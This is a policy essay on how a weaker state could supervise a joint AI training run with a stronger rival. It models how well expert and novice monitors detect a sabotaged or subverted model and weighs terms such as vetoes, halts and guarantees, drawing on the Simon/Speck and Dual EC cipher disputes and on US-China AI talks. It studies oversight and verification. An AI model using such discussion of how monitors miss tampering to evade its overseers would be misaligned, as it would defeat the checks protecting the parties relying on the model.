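The two sides could also fix the training recipe a year before the run. The trainees could then practise on small versions of it, make all the common mistakes and learn what its ordinary faults look like. They would have to master one way of training a model instead of the whole field. The stronger party would also give away less, because the weaker party will see the recipe anyway.

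A long freeze could keep Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory from ending the race, because the laboratory must have the best model in the world to do so, and a two-year-old recipe may not produce it. The freeze would be much easier to accept if research slowed down everywhere, as it would under Plan A. Without such a slowdown, each extra month of teaching would make the weaker party a better supervisor but the model less valuable.

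## Would the weaker party accept the deal?

A party that has had too little time to learn can still refuse to join. Whether it should refuse depends on how likely it thinks sabotage is and on its outside option, which is what it can expect if it rejects or leaves the deal.

### When a clean report is enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest joint model would be worth 40 to the weaker party and a subverted one nothing, while the best model it could build alone would be worth 25. Then

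average value of taking the joint model = 40 × (1 − chance of subversion)

This comes to 25 or more only if the chance of subversion is 37.5% or less. At the 10% used in the earlier examples, the weaker party would accept without checking. But a model that could decide a rivalry is a tempting target for sabotage, so suppose the weaker party initially puts the chance at 50%. Without supervision, the model is then worth 20 to that party, so it refuses.

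In this case, the weaker party watches the run before deciding whether to accept the deal, and can leave without penalty. As before, the expert flags 80% of tampered runs and 5% of honest ones, while the novice flags 30% of tampered runs and 20% of honest ones.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion after an alarm | 94% | 60% |
| Suspicion after a clean report | 17% | 47% |
| Takes the model after a clean report? | Yes | No |
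| Average value of joining | 29.6 | 25 |
| Highest starting suspicion that a clean report can overcome | 74% | 41% |

The expert's party gets an honest model 47.5% of the time, goes alone after an alarm 42.5% of the time, and takes a subverted model the remaining 10%. Its payoff averages 29.6. The novice's party refuses regardless of the report, so the right to supervise adds nothing to the payoff of 25 it already had.

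The weaker party usually loses something by leaving, though. By the end of the run it has put money, chips and its best engineers into the joint model, so going alone might then be worth only 15. That lowers the average for a party with experts to 25.4, barely better than refusing at the start. If going alone at that point were worth less than about 14, even a party with experts should refuse the deal.

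A novice that joins on those terms will take the model even after an alarm. The model is then 60% likely to be subverted, but it is still worth 16 to the novice, more than the 15 from turning the model down. If the novice foresees this, it will not join.

A good supervisor also deters sabotage. If the chance of detection is 80%, a saboteur who loses the prize if caught should cheat only if the gain is more than four times the penalty. If this lowered the starting suspicion from 50% to 20%, and leaving were free, joining would be worth 35.4 to a party with experts. A novice deters sabotage much less, especially if the stronger party knows that nobody will act on the novice's alarms. If a novice's presence lowered the suspicion to 40%, a clean report would barely be enough to persuade the novice's party to accept, and joining would be worth only 25.2.

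A desperate party would decide differently. If going alone were worth 15 from the start, the weaker party would tolerate a suspicion of up to 62.5% and would accept the model whatever its novices reported. Its signature would therefore not be evidence that the supervision worked. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence is significant. A government that believed this would put a low value on going alone.

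### An honest partner loses too

The novice's refusal resembles the problem George Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), in which owners of used cars know their quality and buyers don't. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car ought to sell, since buyers value the cars more than owners do. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is still worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

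Akerlof counted this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheats take from their victims. An honest stronger party also loses when a novice refuses its deal, so it gains by making its partner a better judge. Suppose the deal is worth 15 to the stronger party, whether or not it is honest. It gets nothing from a novice, who always refuses. If its partner is an expert, an honest party gets the deal 95% of the time, for an average value of 14.25, and a saboteur gets it 20% of the time, for an average value of 3. If turning the novice into an expert cost 5, only the honest party would find it worthwhile, so offering to teach would be some evidence of honesty. But a saboteur that valued control of its rival's model at more than 25 would also find teaching worthwhile.

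Better information doesn't remove every obstacle to a deal. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that states fight when both would do better with a bargain partly because they hide what they know about their own strength, and partly because they can't commit to keeping the bargain. Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of repeated dealings doesn't prevent this, because the one who is shot would be dead and unable to retaliate.

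An advantage to attacking first can rule out every agreement. In a hypothetical example, two states dispute a territory, and a war would cause each of them losses equivalent to 10% of it. The first state has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if the other does. It will therefore keep the peace only if it gets at least 60% of the territory, but the second state will attack rather than let it have more than 50%. If the first state's chances were instead 55% and 45%, both states would accept any deal that gave it between 45% and 55%.

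If the finished model could settle the rivalry for good, sabotage is like a first strike, because the victim might be unable to retaliate afterwards. A supervisor who makes sabotage less likely to succeed therefore widens the range of deals that both sides would keep. Having only one model matters less than it seems. Powell (2006) argued, in response to Fearon, that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. Two states could toss a coin for such a prize if each could count on the other to accept the result.

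The weaker party also has to decide how much of its own skill to reveal. Fearon describes how Russia underrated the Japanese army before their war of 1904. Japan couldn't correct the mistake, because Russia would have had no reason to believe a claim that the army was stronger, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A weaker party with a good test for hidden loyalties has the same difficulty. Showing the test might deter a saboteur, but the saboteur would also learn what to avoid. The party could instead let a third country plant faults in some models, then publish how many it caught without revealing the test.

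The stronger party also has secrets to protect. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection has to reveal enough to establish compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and that this trade-off has prevented many agreements. A gap in expertise probably makes the trade-off worse. A novice needs to see more files and hear more explanation to become as confident as an expert, so the stronger party has to reveal more before the weaker party will sign.

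### The refusal of Simon and Speck

In 2014 the United States asked the standards body ISO to approve two ciphers, Simon and Speck, which the NSA had designed for devices with little computing power. Delegates from other countries had to decide whether to accept designs from an agency that knew far more about breaking ciphers than they did.

They had a recent reason for suspicion. In the 2000s, ISO had adopted Dual EC, an encryption component from the NSA. Mathematicians in private industry showed in 2007 that it could hide a backdoor, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that the agency had sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". ISO withdrew its approval of Dual EC. An Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman, said of Simon and Speck, "I don't trust the designers," according to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*.

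There were also reasonable arguments for the ciphers. Anyone could study them, and NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* reports more than 70 outside analyses that support the agency's view of their security. The US government had certified the strongest versions for its own national security systems. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, although he admitted that trust in American government participants was "non-existent".

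The NSA didn't provide a design rationale until 2017, almost four years after it published the ciphers. A design rationale explains why the designers made their choices and which attacks they tried. The document the NSA then circulated covered efficiency at length, but its section on security mostly cited other people's work. Like DES, both ciphers work in rounds, and the security margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack can't reach. The NSA claimed margins of at least 25%. Sceptical delegates combined other figures from the same document and got 18% or less for every version of Speck. The designers revised one of the figures and replied that the delegates had misread the document.

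Delegates also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. Its representatives refused to answer. After the proposal had failed, the agency wrote in an information paper that it knows of no technique that would let anyone exploit the ciphers, an assurance that might have helped more if it had come earlier.

The first national ballot, early in 2017, fell one vote short of approval by two thirds of those voting, with 15 countries in favor, 8 against and 26 abstaining. The NSA then dropped the weaker versions. The second ballot went 15 to 7 and the third 14 to 8. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, 8 of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, 4 voted to continue and 4 abstained.

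Many national standards bodies can't assess every proposal they receive, so they abstain or approve by default. The countries that led the resistance, including Germany, Japan and Israel, had their own cryptographers. The novices in the earlier example should refuse, but at ISO, refusing with reasons took some expertise. Nobody had to use the ciphers, so a country risked little by abstaining.

For the same reason, the delegates gave up little by refusing. Similar ciphers already existed, and Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, thought there were legitimate questions about whether new ones were needed. If an existing cipher is worth 38, a new one 40 and a backdoored one nothing, a buyer should switch only if they think the chance of a backdoor is 5% or less. The delegates may therefore have sensibly rejected ciphers that had no backdoors. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected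 by the ISO* (2018), Bruce Schneier doubted that the ciphers contained any. ISO's working group said its decision was not a statement about their security, and in November 2018 ISO published separate standards that use both ciphers in radio tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

The NSA's conduct made it harder for doubters to change their minds. Two of the designers edited the draft standard, so they handled objections to their own work. Witnesses also told Reuters that, at a meeting in Jaipur, NSA officials had questioned the critics' expertise. A stronger party that wants consent to a training recipe should let someone else run the review and prepare its design rationale before anyone asks for it.

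### Why states accept inspections they couldn't run

Most IAEA members couldn't inspect an enrichment plant themselves, yet they let the agency's inspectors in and rely on their conclusions. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes their consent largely to fear. States that believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk put up with inspections they might otherwise have found expensive or intrusive, because the alternative, a world in which many countries had the bomb, looked worse.

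Small member states let inspectors in out of fear, but they have better reasons to rely on the results. If the agency wrongly clears a country, it misleads expert states as well as novices. The expert states have satellites and spies that could reveal the error, and a small member can count on them to complain. In a joint run between two parties, nobody else shares the weaker party's interest in an honest model unless the agreement brings in third countries that will also use it.

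Relying on an IAEA report also doesn't require a government to install anything. If the report wrongly clears a distant reactor, the government may suffer no harm for years, if ever, whereas the weaker party would use the shared model in its own ministries and companies. So the nuclear record is weak evidence that states would accept a joint run on the same basis.

### Terms that might win consent

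The weaker party would probably ask first for a veto over release. The parties could enforce it by encrypting the weights so that nobody can run the model without a key from each side. Finke describes a similar idea for whole countries, in which each signatory could halt AI development by withholding its key. A veto doesn't help a novice decide whether to use it, but it does mean that a saboteur whose partner walks away gets no model either. The stronger party will worry that its partner might block a model nobody has sabotaged, either by mistake or to extract trade concessions. The parties could make the veto temporary, so that it blocks release for, say, 90 days while a panel with a neutral third member hears the dispute.

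The right to stop the run is more useful to a novice if it comes with a fixed allowance of halts that require no reasons, such as ten of up to 48 hours each. The novice then doesn't have to win an urgent argument with better engineers or explain every false alarm to an impatient government. The stronger party also knows the longest delay it could face. Since both sides already store and hash the records, the novice can save its halts for irreversible decisions.

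The parties could also stage the run, training a small model together, then a larger one, and deciding after each whether to go on. The weaker party would learn what ordinary faults look like and keep its outside option for longer. But good behaviour in the early stages is poor evidence of honesty in the last one, because a saboteur has good reason to wait for the model that matters. Fearon's point about repeated dealings applies to staged runs too.

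The weaker party could replace its novices with experts by choosing its own auditor. In the example with free exit, this raises the average value of joining from 25 to 29.6, so the weaker party should pay at most 4.6 for it. An honest stronger party with 14.25 at stake could afford more. It might therefore pay the auditor's fee into a fund it doesn't control, while the weaker party chooses the auditor.

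Badly designed compensation can do harm. After a clean report from a novice, the joint model is worth 21.3 to the weaker party, so an extra payment of 3.7 would persuade it to accept. But a payment of 5 would persuade it to accept with no supervision, and a saboteur could easily afford that. A guarantee works better because it pays out only if somebody later finds that the stronger party subverted the model. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a guarantee of about 16 would persuade the novice, and an honest party would expect to keep its money. A third party would have to hold the money from the start, since a state that had just lost control of its most important AI system might be unable to collect.

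Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that they mainly set out what happens when one state wants to leave early. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, requires a state that withdraws to explain which extraordinary events led it to do so. This requirement doesn't prevent arguments, and the legitimacy of North Korea's withdrawal is still disputed. For a treaty that caps the computing power behind any one AI model, Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

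What a party can take when it leaves a joint run matters more than how much notice it must give. If it gets nothing, its alternatives to staying get worse as the run goes on, until the less expert party would accept almost any terms. If it gets a copy of the latest checkpoint, either side might leave a week before the end with a nearly finished model. A compromise would let a departing party recover some of its computing power and take the checkpoint from the end of the last completed stage, which both sides have had time to examine. The stronger party would still have to accept that its partner might leave with a useful model.

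### Is Plan A a deal?

Any such agreement also needs a way to settle disputes that its terms don't cover. The AI Futures Project called its proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI "The Deal", and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that it covers only half of what a deal needs. Plan A explains how each country could see the other's computing and destroy it, though it would lose its own as a result, but contains almost nothing on how the two would decide what to forbid.

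In the plan's example, a Chinese company in 2031 makes progress on AI that learns on the job. This frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic replies that governments normally sign agreements to replace this kind of contest with a narrower procedure, as WTO members did for trade disputes, and that they would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without one.

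One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that transparency with improvised bargaining was still better than the status quo. That may well be true for the world, but each government compares the deal with its own best alternative, so it can reject a deal that would make the world safer.

The critic also doubts that China would feel it needs the deal. The United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that a gap of months could be fatal. The author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. In general, the party that is falling behind has a stronger wish for a deal, but it may also be less able to judge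 what it is signing.

Expertise matters most in the critic's comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles, and each side knows that the other can detect them. A dangerous AI project has no comparably clear sign, so a government would have to decide whether to destroy both countries' computing on the advice of experts who disagree. A less expert government would find it even harder to judge which experts were right. A joint run has an advantage here because the parties can predict many of the likely disputes, such as whether to accept a repair or release a checkpoint, and agree in advance who decides them.

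### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

No official on either side has proposed terms like these. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and American analysts disagreed about its purpose. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wanted agreements to constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a mechanism to manage crises. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas went too far, and recommended a regular exchange of technical practice in which neither side gives anything up. They also report that Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws.

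Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026) makes a similar argument. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, thought that binding agreements were probably impossible for now, and that each country should make its own AI safer while learning what the other does. An American official can't simply believe a Chinese one who claims to take a risk seriously, but a few hours of technical conversation are often enough to tell whether somebody has thought hard about it. Sheehan wanted the talks to build confidence in the other side's understanding, whatever its intentions. That approach requires a listener who knows enough to recognise understanding, so it would work less well for a novice.

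In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argued that, from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models can't be separated from those companies' interests. Dong rejected the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating, and called for verification that is continuous, independent and jointly designed. Dong was writing as a scholar and did not propose a joint training run, but the weaker party in one would have good reason to make the same demands.

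In September, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents, but they didn't even use the same name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue". The names differed mostly because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence".

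On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. At the APEC summit in the same city, Trump said that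 the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The meeting also came days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and that the two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A state that limits its rival's access to chips is trying to worsen the rival's outside option. This could make the rival keener on a joint run, but also more suspicious of the state offering it. The planned exchange on testing is a more promising start, because it would let each side see how well the other can examine a model.
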